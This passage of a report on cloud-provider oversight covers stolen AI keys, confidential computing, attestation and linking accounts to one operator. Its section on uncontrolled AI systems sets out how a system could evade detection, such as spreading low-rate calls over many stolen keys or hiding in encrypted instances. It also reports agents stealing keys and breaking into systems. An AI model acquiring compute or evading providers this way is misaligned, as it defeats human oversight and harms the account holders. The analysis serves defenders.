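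If all the costs in the first case came from those calls, the victim was losing about $125,000 an hour. At that rate, an alarm that took half an hour would have come after about $60,000 of misuse. Mining runs up costs more slowly because each machine's hourly cost is limited. At $32.77 an hour, the GPU machine in Sysdig's case would cost $786 a day, so a thief would need about 127 of them to run up $100,000 in a day. Each machine would appear in the control-plane log, but a thief with a key to a hosted model doesn't need to start any.

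The intruder in the 500,000-call case was supplying stolen keys to Jet Night, which sells unlimited access to AI models for about $60 a month. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google calls such services LLM Mixers. They pool stolen keys and spread subscribers' requests across them, which also hides where the requests came from. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably caused by victims revoking their keys, but revoking one victim's key doesn't shut down the service.

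#### Four days of warning

A thief may wait several days before exploiting a stolen key. In October 2026 a series of attacks hit platforms where developers build and run AI applications. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine platforms that had disclosed incidents by the end of the month. The intruders were mainly looking for customers' stored keys to AI models. Read and McCarthy, who work for the Google-owned security company Wiz, traced what happened to two large customers' keys.

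Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the theft, with a single call from a home internet address. Over the following days each key received between 14 and 120 unauthorised calls a day, apparently from a program checking that it still worked. On the fourth day, the thieves called many models once each, through dozens of addresses, to see which models they could use. A few hours later someone checked the first account's quotas, and heavy use began 22 seconds after that. The thieves made about 800,000 calls over 30 hours before someone disabled the key.

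Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the second key turned up later, seven days after the theft, in what appeared to be a resale operation. The operation made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. Wiz puts the cost of the two cases together at over $100,000 at list prices, or about six cents per successful call. The Jet Night case cost roughly $2 a call, so the number of calls is a poor guide to the damage.

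A volume alarm would have missed the first few days. An alarm for new addresses could have caught the first test call, because much of the legitimate traffic had come from the hacked platform's own machines. The victims had four days in one case and seven in the other to disable the keys before most of the damage. Customers whose legitimate traffic comes from predictable places therefore have a better chance of stopping this misuse than the speed of the heavy use suggests, but other customers do not.

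Automatic limits can work faster than any investigation. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a CrowdStrike case from May 2026 in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limit slowed the traffic. But thieves have evaded these limits. In the first Wiz case, they used a setting that spread calls over many regions, and the limits blocked only about 6% of the calls. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, another group kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts and watched the victim's billing page to track spending.

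| Case | Speed of the misuse | Time until a response |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, May 2026 | Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | Two minutes, by an automatic limit |
| Railway, October 2026 | Keys stolen in the attack led to about $740,000 of model use | 26 hours to contain the intrusion |
| First Wiz key, October 2026 | About 800,000 calls in 30 hours, after four quiet days | More than five days after the theft |
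| Amazon's Artex case, October 2026 | Agents stole keys continuously | 33 days |
| Permiso's decoy key, 2024 | More than 75,000 prompts in two days, about 40 days after the leak | Same day to recognise the leak, 37 days to restrict the key |

The last column includes different kinds of response, from slowing requests to removing an intruder, so its average wouldn't be a typical response time. The Railway figure, from TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, covers the intrusion at the hosting company but not how long each stolen key kept working elsewhere.

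In the Permiso case, AWS identified the problem long before it took effective action. According to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitHub on 25 June 2024. AWS warned Permiso that day, and on 1 August it applied a policy meant to quarantine compromised keys. The surge in prompts came about three days later, so the policy evidently did not stop model calls. AWS objected that Permiso had deliberately ignored good security practice and said its services had worked as designed.

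### Who notices first

In the October attacks, Fireworks AI detected its own intrusion, while Northflank learned of one from Wiz. In the attack on OpenCode, which stores developers' keys to several AI services, customers reported suspicious charges while the company was investigating. Playtech.ro's *Hackerii au atacat un instrument AI folosit de programatori* mentions one user who received alerts about unusual spending from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at almost the same time. Each of those companies could see a jump in one account, but the user could see all three jumps, which together were much better evidence of theft.

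Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that OpenCode notified affected users on 17 October, the day after the attack, but some had already received bills of more than $1,000. Customers who don't set up alerts may find out only from the monthly invoice, weeks after a thief operating at the speeds Google describes would have finished.

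The provider is more likely to notice mining than stolen model calls, because mining uses up the capacity of its machines. In December 2025 intruders installed mining software on some customers' workloads at Railway. According to *Incident Report* (Dunnagan and Chen, 2025), the attack slowed services and disrupted the network, and Railway traced these problems to the mining program and blocked it. Stolen model calls run on the model provider's accelerators, so the victim's own machines don't slow down.

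A provider that refunds stolen use has a direct financial reason to detect it early, so who pays for stolen use may affect how hard a provider looks for it. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that AWS and Google have begun refunding Railway's customers, OpenAI is considering claims individually, and the model reseller OpenRouter is enforcing its no-refund policy.

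Providers can also be too quick to act. In February 2026, Railway introduced new abuse-detection rules that stopped legitimate workloads, including databases. The mistake affected under 3% of the company's fleet, according to Over (2026) in *Incident Report*. In May, Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's own production account. The outage lasted about eight hours and, according to Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) in *Incident Report*, spread to workloads that Railway hosted on AWS and on its own machines.

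### What carries over to an uncontrolled AI system

An AI system that takes over a cloud account to get more computing power may leave the same traces as a human thief, such as new keys, quota requests and machines the customer didn't order. A provider can act on these traces without knowing whether the intruder is a person or a program.

Amazon found a campaign that came close to this situation. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes how agents running on Artex, an open-source security testing tool, stole keys to AI models from poorly protected applications. The agents checked the keys, added the working ones to a shared pool, and used that pool to make the model calls they needed to steal more. The campaign began on 3 October 2026, and Amazon disrupted it on 5 November.

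Amazon learned how the agents worked from requests they sent to its decoy servers, which imitated popular AI services. The requests contained the agents' working notes, including records of their attacks. Decoys are useful against any system that searches the internet for keys, but a more careful agent wouldn't send its notes to a server it had just found. People directed this campaign, choosing which countries to attack and which targets to avoid.

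The methods for finding cryptocurrency miners transfer poorly to AI workloads. Ordinary customers have little reason to run mining software, but thousands of honest customers run the same AI software as a dangerous system would. Agents also don't connect to anything as distinctive as a mining pool. An agent has to contact a model, but if the model is commercial, legitimate applications on the same host contact it too.

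Thieves are also easier to find because they want as much computing as possible before the victim notices. An AI system trying to survive could use much less. The two keys that Wiz followed stayed valid for days while each received up to 120 unauthorised calls a day. A system with 100 such keys could make 12,000 calls a day without exceeding that rate on any of them. That is about one call every seven seconds, enough to keep an agent running continuously, though how much it could accomplish would depend on the task.

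Hijacking also leaves a victim who has reason to complain, unlike cases where an operator pays for its own account or a miner opens thousands of free ones. If a developer's own agents do the harm, as OpenAI's did in July, the calls come from the developer's usual accounts with valid credentials, and the developer may expect a large bill.

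## What encryption and confidential computing hide

A cloud provider usually has to look at a machine's files, traffic or memory to learn which program it is running. A customer can encrypt all three, and what the provider can still read depends on who holds each key.

### Who holds the keys

Cloud providers commonly encrypt stored data by default, with keys they manage themselves. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but the provider can still decrypt it. A customer who wants more control can use a *customer-managed key*. The key stays in the provider's key service, but the customer decides who may use it and can disable it. Some customers encrypt their files before uploading them, so the provider never has the key and can't recognise a stolen model by comparing the file's hash with a known hash.

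When two computers set up an encrypted connection, they normally create a fresh key that only they hold, so the provider carrying their traffic can't read a command sent to an agent or recognise model weights in a download. The provider still needs the addresses to deliver the data, so its flow records are as complete as they would be without encryption. Some customers let the provider's equipment handle the encryption at the edge of its network, which gives the provider's software access to the content.

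Encrypting disks and connections doesn't protect data while a program is using it. To run a model, a machine has to decrypt the weights and prompts into memory, and the keys for its disks and connections are usually in memory too. A provider that can read memory can therefore get around both kinds of encryption. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* notes that cloud hardware has typically lacked a way to isolate all of a customer's data. Confidential computing adds one by keeping memory encrypted with a key that the provider's software can't access.

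| What the customer encrypts | Who holds the key | What the provider loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data, with the provider's key | The provider | Nothing, though its contracts limit what it may read |
| Stored data, with a customer-managed key | The provider's key service, under the customer's control | Some malware scans, and all access if the customer disables the key |
| Stored data, before uploading it | The customer | The content, and any way to match files by hash |
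| Traffic | The two computers that are communicating | The content, but not the addresses, times or volume |
| Memory in use | The processor | Running programs, prompts, weights, and any keys in memory |

### How a processor encrypts a virtual machine

AMD's version of confidential computing is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. They differ in detail but work in roughly the same way.

1. The customer requests a confidential instance, and the processor sets up an encryption key for it that the hypervisor can't read.
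2. The host loads the instance's first software. The processor calculates a hash of that software, called a *measurement*.
3. Programs run as usual. Data is unencrypted inside the processor, which encrypts it on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back.
4. If the hypervisor tries to read the instance's private memory, it gets scrambled data or an error.
5. The processor also prevents the hypervisor from changing that memory or replacing it with an older copy.
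6. The instance shares part of its memory with the host so that it can use disks and the network. The hypervisor can read this part, so the instance must encrypt anything there that it wants to hide.

Confidential computing alone doesn't hide traffic. If a program inside a confidential instance sends unencrypted messages, the provider can read them.

AMD built its protection in stages. According to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*, the original SEV encrypted memory, a second version protected the processor's registers (which hold the values it is working on), and SEV-SNP added the defence against tampering. Intel instead places a small program between the hypervisor and the customer's instance. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains that this program runs in its own isolated memory and manages the separation between the two.

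AMD (2020) describes SEV-SNP's protections as design goals and does not guarantee them. Researchers have published physical attacks on such protections, including one that AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* treats as outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

### How a GPU joins the protected zone

Encrypting the CPU's memory is of little use to an AI customer if the same data is exposed on the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how NVIDIA's two most recent generations of data-centre GPU extend the protection to the GPU.

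1. The host turns on the GPU's confidential mode and resets the chip, which then runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The hypervisor passes the whole GPU to one confidential instance and can no longer read the GPU's memory.
3. NVIDIA's driver, inside the instance, and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared key. The messages they exchange pass through the host but don't reveal the key.
4. The instance checks a signed report from the GPU, and only then lets programs use it.
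5. To send data to the GPU, the instance encrypts it and puts it in shared memory. The GPU collects the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it internally.
6. When the customer deletes the instance, the GPU clears its state and the keys disappear.

The GPUs in an eight-GPU server exchange data directly, which creates another weak point. Hopper GPUs send this data unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs.

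*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reports that customers can switch to confidential mode without modifying their programs. An operator therefore needs no special skill to hide an AI system this way.

### What attestation proves

The signed report in step 4 is an example of attestation, in which hardware provides signed evidence of the software it has loaded. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says the company fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory and never exposes it to software or to the host. The GPU signs a report on its hardware and firmware, and the processor adds measurements of the instance. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of known good values. If both checks pass, the customer sends the instance the key that decrypts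 its model. These checks usually happen once, at start-up.

AWS added attestation to its ordinary instances, including those with GPUs and AI chips, only in September 2025 (AWS, 2025). Customers could already configure an instance so that their own administrators had no access to it, but they could not verify that a given instance was configured this way.

Attestation measures only what the machine loaded at launch. If that was a standard operating system and a GPU driver, the report shows an outsider that both are genuine, but not which model the customer later copied onto the machine. Proving which model is running requires the measured software to include a program that hashes the weights before loading them, rejects any that don't match the expected hash, and cannot be replaced.

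### Availability and cost

Cloud customers can rent confidential GPUs, but mostly one at a time. As of September 2026, Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* listed an H100 machine in three zones and a newer machine, the G4, in 36. The G4 became generally available on 7 August with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU. Google Cloud lists its processor protection as AMD SEV, which lacks the defence against tampering that AMD added later. Google doesn't offer confidential mode on its own AI chips or on clusters of GPU machines working on one job. Microsoft offers a confidential machine with a single H100, whose 94 gigabytes of memory can fit a model with 70 billion weights if each weight takes one byte, but not if each takes two.

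AWS instead limits staff access to every Nitro instance, without customers having to order this separately. On newer processors it also encrypts all memory, and an instance that uses AMD SEV-SNP gets its own encryption key. Customers who rely on Nitro alone have to trust hardware and software that AWS designed, while those who use SEV-SNP or TDX rely on a chip company that doesn't run the data centre.

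The slowdown from confidential computing comes mainly from moving data and instructions in and out of the GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on one server with confidential mode on and off. Launching a single GPU operation took 15.7 microseconds with the mode on and 3.45 with it off. Their test program launched about 181 operations for each step of generating text, and confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long. When they bundled all the operations into one launch, a step took 1.04 times as long with the mode on as with it off.

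| Hardware and source | Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, Asad and Grunseid | Inference with modified software | Under 1% of throughput |
| One B200, Asad and Grunseid | Inference with standard software | 35–39% of throughput |
| Eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid | Inference, long answers | About 3% of throughput |
| Eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid | Inference, short answers | About 14% of throughput |
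| Eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid | Training | 11–24% more time |
| B300 server, NVIDIA | Inference | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |

Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both sources have a stake in the results. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but the 14 settings in its own table lost an average of 3.9%. Even so, the two sets of results are similar, and most of the overheads are well below those of the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested. Unlike those disguises, confidential computing hides the content of the work rather than its power pattern, but its overhead is small enough that it would deter few operators.

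Confidential mode is poorly suited to very large training runs for now. Asad and Grunseid report that it blocks the usual direct route between a GPU and the network, so data for another machine must pass through the encrypted link to the processor at about 10 gigabytes a second. The 140 gigabytes of corrections for a model with 70 billion weights would take 14 seconds to leave through one GPU's link, or nearly two seconds if eight GPUs shared the work. The same link slows model loading. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier finding that switching between models is quicker without confidential mode. Both limits may ease, because NVIDIA and the processor makers are working on a direct encrypted connection that avoids the detour through shared memory.

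### What the host still sees

Confidential computing does not change most of the provider's business records, because the provider still has to place the instance on a machine, supply it with power, carry its traffic and charge for it.

| What the host still sees | How it knows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Account and credential | Control-plane log | Who was using the credential |
| Size, including the number of GPUs | The customer's request | What the instance uses them for |
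| Placement on a host and its accelerators | The provider chose it | Which programs are running there |
| Start and stop times | Control-plane log and billing | What happened in between |
| Power | Meters on the server or rack | The data and the model |
| Volume and timing of traffic | Network equipment | The content, if the customer encrypts it |
| Destinations of traffic | Network equipment | Anything beyond a relay |
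| Amount of data stored, read and written | Storage system | The content, if the customer encrypts it |

The provider also knows that an instance is confidential, because the customer has to request that when creating it, and on Google Cloud can't convert an existing instance. Using a confidential instance is weak evidence of bad intent, since hospitals and banks have legal reasons to protect the data they process. Nertney and Mandakolathur give privacy law as one of the main reasons for the technology.

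Full confidential mode removes some GPU measurements. NVIDIA says this mode turns off all performance counters so that no one can use them to infer what the chip is doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the counters on an H100 normally track calculations, instructions, memory accesses, and traffic to other GPUs and to the processor, among other things. Asad and Grunseid confirm that tracing individual GPU operations doesn't work in this mode, and that the usual timer can return negative values. An investigator therefore couldn't use the detailed counters that researchers have used to identify models.

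NVIDIA seems to mean only these profiling counters by "all", because Asad and Grunseid could still compare how busy the GPUs were and how much power they drew. These basic readings are among the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training, but the host generally can't read them from a passed-through GPU anyway. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that a confidential GPU also limits the server's management controller to reading the card's health.

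NVIDIA offers a developer mode that re-enables the counters and disables some of the protections. A provider would struggle to use it to spy on a customer, because the mode appears in the attestation report. Measuring power from outside should still work, since Asad and Grunseid found that encryption doesn't increase power draw and sometimes lowers it when a GPU waits longer for data. A classifier trained on ordinary GPUs might need new training examples that include those pauses.

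### Stopping a workload without reading it

The host can't read a confidential workload, but by design it can still stop it. Intel states that the hypervisor still controls the machine's resources, and that TDX does not aim to protect an instance from a host that denies it service. In its guidance for the Linux kernel, Intel adds that the host can deny service by default because it fully controls the instance's resources. Singh notes that the hypervisor on AMD systems also controls scheduling, so it can stop giving the instance processor time.

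Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing about GPUs, say software can't block an attack in which a malicious host cuts a customer's network access or disconnects the power. A provider would take the same steps in an emergency. The workload also can't use the protection against the host, because Intel doesn't give confidential instances the ability to deny service to the hypervisor. An AI system in a confidential instance can therefore keep its memory secret, but it can't use the encryption to stop the provider from taking back the machine.

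How the provider stops a workload affects any later investigation. Cutting the network leaves the keys in place, but deleting the instance or resetting the GPU destroys them, so no one, including the customer, can read whatever remains in memory.

### What the provider can no longer do

Confidential computing stops Google's memory scanner from working, and if the host copies an instance's memory, the copy contains only encrypted data. A court order wouldn't help if the provider has no key to hand over. The customer can usually still log in and inspect the instance, so encryption is a small obstacle when an honest developer has lost control of its own system. The exception is an instance that the customer has set up to keep out its own administrators.

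Encryption and confidential computing make it much harder to distinguish two workloads that belong to the same customer. Suppose a company runs 40 confidential instances of the same size. Thirty-nine answer questions from its customers, and one runs a model directing an attack through a sandbox at another provider. All 40 exchange small encrypted messages with outside addresses. If the company's cloud provider knows the sandbox's address, it can search its flow records for connections to that address. But if the attack traffic goes through a relay that the other instances also use, the provider can't use those records to tell the attacking instance from the rest.

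The provider could then ask the customer, compare the timing of traffic with the attack, or cut off all 40 instances. It could also search by elimination, disconnecting half of the remaining candidates each round and checking whether the attack stops. This takes at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ rounds for *n* instances, or six for 40. If an interruption shows up within five minutes, the search takes up to half an hour and disrupts the company's legitimate service throughout. The search fails if the attack pauses on its own or if the system can resume on another instance, and the first disconnection may alert the operator.

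### Making customers prove what they run

Attestation today mostly helps customers check their providers, but providers could also use it to check customers. AWS says its version can prove to any party what software an instance is running. A law or contract could require customers to send the provider a signed report of the code and model on each instance, which the provider could keep with the account records.

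The main argument for keeping a hash on file for every instance is that it could help a provider stop a particular model wherever it runs, which Heim and colleagues judged impossible without seeing code or data. The provider could find all the declared copies of a model with a single search. It would learn the hash but not the weights or the prompts, so customers would give up less privacy than under memory scanning. The necessary hardware is also already on sale, whereas *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips designed to meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

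Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could agree to let a machine run only code they have both approved, and could check that the model a developer submits for testing is the one it deploys. They caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for a lower standard, similar to the one nuclear inspectors apply, in which tampering must leave traces but need not be impossible. That could suit a treaty, where discovered tampering has consequences, but it is less helpful during an attack, when a provider needs to know at once whether a report is true.

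Deciding which models to allow is harder than collecting the hashes. An operator can get around a blocklist of dangerous models by changing one weight very slightly, which produces a new hash. Permitting only approved models prevents this, but every customer then needs approval for each retrained model and perhaps for each software update, and large customers may make many such changes a day. Whoever runs the list would also gain considerable power over what people may compute.

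An approved hash doesn't show that a workload is harmless either. The same public model can serve a school or an attacker, depending on the instructions it receives after launch. An agent's program may contain no model, because it calls one hosted by another company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's tests, so a rule that required only the developer's approval of the software would probably have let them run.

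The requirement could also leave the provider knowing less overall. If customers have to use confidential mode to produce a convincing report, the provider gets a hash at start-up but can no longer scan memory afterwards. Attestation without encrypted memory would preserve that ability, but outsiders would have to trust the provider not to tamper with the workload. Governments could limit the burden by exempting small customers, but a trained model can run on a single GPU, so the exemption would cover many of the systems a provider might need to find.

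## Linking many accounts to one operator

A rule that exempts small customers gives a large one a reason to split its work among several accounts. An operator with several accounts can also keep a system running after the provider closes one of them. A provider that has found one account therefore has to look for the others.

Most customers who hold many accounts have ordinary reasons. Companies often use one account for testing and another for their live product, so that a mistake in testing can't damage the product. They may give each department its own account to keep the bills separate, and they inherit more accounts when they buy other companies. The provider usually knows that these accounts belong together because they share a contract or a central bill.

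Other operators open separate accounts to deceive the provider. They may want to claim a free trial repeatedly, return after a ban, or keep each account below the size at which the provider starts asking questions. Some register accounts under stolen identities or in the names of shell companies, which exist mainly on paper.

### Signals that link accounts

Providers can compare accounts using records they already hold, without reading customers' files. One of the most useful is the SSH key, which customers use to log in to their machines. The customer keeps one half of the key secret and gives the provider the other half to install on new machines, so the provider can check whether two accounts use the same key.

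| Shared signal | Strength | How unrelated accounts can come to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card or bank account | Strong | An accountant pays for several clients, or thieves use the same stolen card |
| Phone number | Medium | People rent numbers briefly to receive a sign-up code |
| Device and browser traits, such as screen size, fonts and software versions | Weak to medium | Companies buy identical laptops |
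| Sign-in address | Strong for a home, weak for a large office or a relay | Many people use the same connection |
| SSH key | Very strong | A contractor installs one key for several clients |
| Machine image | Strong if private, worthless if public | Someone has shared the image |
| Deployment script, a program that sets up machines | Strong if unusual | Both customers copied it from a tutorial |
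| Traffic between the accounts | Medium | One company is the other's customer |
| Timing of sign-ups or activity | Weak once, stronger if repeated | Coincidence, or ordinary working hours |

The lack of a match between two accounts is weak evidence that they have different operators. An operator can create a new browser profile for free and a new SSH key in seconds. A new payment card in a believable name is harder to get, so operators who need many accounts are more likely to reuse one.

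### Adding up the evidence

The provider can treat its records as a *graph*, in which each account is a point and each shared signal is a line between two points. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, so the provider would compare only pairs that share something fairly rare.

Statisticians developed a way to weigh such evidence in the 1950s and 1960s, to find records of the same person in different files. For each signal, they compare how often it matches when two records belong together with how often it matches when they don't. The first rate divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, and its logarithm is the signal's weight:

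*w* = log₁₀[P(match | same operator) ÷ P(match | different operators)].

If the signals are independent of one another, the provider can add their weights:

log₁₀(final odds) = log₁₀(starting odds) + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + …

The starting odds are the odds that two accounts have the same operator before the provider looks at their signals. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and expects the operator of a suspicious one to hold about ten others. The odds that any particular account is one of those ten are then about 1 to 100,000, a base-10 logarithm of −5. If the provider wants odds of at least 100 to 1 (a logarithm of 2) before it links two accounts, their shared signals must have a total weight of at least 7.

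The rates below are invented, but a provider could estimate real ones from accounts whose ownership it knows, such as those under one contract. Honest companies have no reason to hide that their accounts are connected, so these estimates would overstate how often a dishonest operator reuses a card or key.

| Shared signal | Pairs with the same operator that match | Pairs with different operators that match | Weight |
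|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key | 20% | 0.2 in a million | 6 |
| Payment card | 30% | 3 in a million | 5 |
| Office address | 40% | 40 in a million | 4 |
| Deployment script | 30% | 300 in a million | 3 |
| Browser traits | 20% | 2,000 in a million | 2 |
| Opened in the same week | 5% | 5,000 in a million | 1 |

Signals that don't match should slightly reduce the total. Two accounts with different cards, for example, lose about 0.15. The example ignores these deductions.

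#### How two innocent customers join the cluster

Suppose account A is attacking other computers, and the provider finds these links:

| Pair | Shared signals | Total weight | Odds of one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Card, deployment script | 8 | 1,000 to 1 |
| B and C | SSH key, opened in the same week | 7 | 100 to 1 |
| C and D | Office address, browser traits, opened in the same week | 7 | 100 to 1 |
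| D and E | SSH key, deployment script | 9 | 10,000 to 1 |

Every pair reaches the threshold. If the provider's software puts all connected accounts into one cluster, it will group A to E together, although D and E belong to two companies not involved in the attack.

D's owner rents desks in a shared office where C's operator also works. The landlord sends traffic from all its buildings through one internet address, and 4,000 of the provider's accounts sign in from it. An unrelated account therefore has a 4,000-in-a-million chance of using that address, not 40 in a million. The weight of the address falls from 4 to 2, and the odds that C and D have the same operator fall from 100:1 to 1:1. The provider can avoid this mistake by counting how many accounts use each address.

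Counting how many accounts share a key doesn't prevent a false link between D and E. Both companies hired the same contractor, who set up their machines with her own key and script. Because the key is on only 30 accounts, the calculation gives it a lot of weight as evidence of a common operator. However, the calculation compares only two possibilities, that D and E have the same operator or that they are unrelated, and doesn't include a shared contractor. It also counts the key and the script as separate evidence, although both come from the contractor. A reviewer might notice that the 30 accounts have different names, payment cards and sign-in addresses.

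A stricter rule would require each new account to match several members of the cluster. That would exclude D, which shares nothing with A or B, but it would also exclude C, which belongs to the attacker but shares nothing with A.

The more links a cluster depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If a cluster depends on 100 links, each with odds of 100 to 1 of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that every link is right is (100/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The provider should therefore check how an account was linked to the cluster before suspending that account.

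### PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts

The best-documented case of mass account creation on cloud platforms is a campaign that researchers call PurpleUrchin, in which a South African group mined cryptocurrency between 2019 and 2022 with computing that was free or that it did not pay for. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, published in January 2023 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the group Automated Libra. It attributes more than 130,000 accounts to the group, including 100,723 on Heroku, a service that runs customers' applications. In November 2022 the group was also opening three to five accounts a minute on GitHub, a site where programmers store and run code. At that rate it could open 4,320 to 7,200 a day.

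Each account was too small to attract much attention. One of the largest unpaid bills Unit 42 found was $190. The group either used a free allowance until it ran out, or ran up a bill on a fake or possibly stolen card and then abandoned the account.

Sysdig had exposed the campaign in October 2022, after finding about 2,900 accounts on three platforms, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions*. Unit 42 found more than 40 times as many because it had over 250 gigabytes of data from the operation, including the containers that created the accounts and logs of the group's access. It also traced more than 40 cryptocurrency wallets and the security certificates of the group's websites. A provider would not normally have most of this evidence, so the case shows how many accounts one operator can hold, but not how many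 a provider could link from its own records.

GitHub and Heroku could have seen some of the repetition. The group gave its accounts and projects random names, but it generated its mining jobs from a template, and each job used one of five configurations. Comparing deployment scripts would reveal thousands of new accounts running variants of the same five configurations, even if no two accounts shared a payment card or an address.

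Free-trial abuse led many such providers to slow down sign-up with CAPTCHAs or ask for a valid card. PurpleUrchin got past several of these defences. Heroku went further and dropped its free plans in November 2022, citing fraud and abuse. It had announced the decision in August, before Sysdig published its findings on PurpleUrchin, so the change can't be attributed to the group's exposure.

### Fraudulent accounts at an AI developer

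The most recent comparable cases involve access to hosted AI models instead of free computing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from the company's Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges. The developers allegedly wanted to train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation.

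Anthropic says it linked accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata (technical details sent with each request). In DeepSeek's case, traffic from different accounts was synchronised, apparently to spread the load. To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic matched some metadata to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and the timing of other activity to MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic competes with these companies and did not publish the underlying records, although US security agencies made similar accusations in September.

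After these campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks in February on the types of accounts that fraudsters had exploited most often, including student and start-up accounts. In June it reported a larger campaign. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* describes a letter to US officials alleging that people linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April and June. Alibaba had no comment. If the allegation is right, the tighter checks did not stop an operator from assembling as many accounts as before.

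Those figures work out to about 13 exchanges per account per day over three months, which an ordinary user could easily exceed. An alarm on each account's volume might therefore have missed most of the accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that the US agencies recommend watching for, including round-the-clock use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts.

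Relays complicate linking accounts to one operator. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) reports that Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, found more than 80,000 servers that pool AI accounts and give customers their own keys. Accounts behind one relay share an address and often have similar request timing, so software may correctly group them under the relay's owner, but the model provider still doesn't know which of the relay's customers sent a given request. In one case, Anthropic found a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so closing the network would have cut off those customers too.

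A cloud provider renting out machines wouldn't see prompts, but it could compare accounts' SSH keys and machine images and look for traffic between the accounts. It might also have fewer accounts to search, because few customers rent large numbers of accelerators.

### Checking identities before renting out machines

Providers could make hidden accounts harder to open by verifying customers first, a practice banks call *know your customer*, or KYC. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require KYC for customers who use enough computing to train a leading model. The suggested initial threshold is about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which reportedly cost $50 million.

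A company above that threshold would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and a general description of what it will use the computing for. It would also identify its *beneficial owners*, the people who control it or own at least 25% of it, with their dates of birth, home addresses and government identity numbers. The provider would check these details against official registers and watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. It would also track the running total of computing, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

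Customers can evade thresholds by splitting their activity. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments among accounts or days, a practice Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim expect cloud customers to do the same and would make providers responsible for spotting one customer posing as several. If an operator's three accounts each use 40% of the threshold, none triggers even the first warning. Together they use 120%, so the provider has to link the accounts to apply the threshold properly.

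Egan and Heim also suggest checking that whoever rents the machines is a legitimate legal entity, to prevent an AI system from acquiring computing power for itself. But their scheme does not cover running finished models, and a system seeking only a few machines would probably fall far below the scheme's threshold.

#### What the law requires

The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule on 29 January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, it would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to carry out monitoring and reporting. Providers would have to report any dealings with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically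 Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology* explains that the reporting duty would apply when a provider knew of such training or was aware that it was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately staying ignorant.

The rule relies on a 2021 presidential order on foreign cyberattacks and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not final, based on a copy from March 2025.

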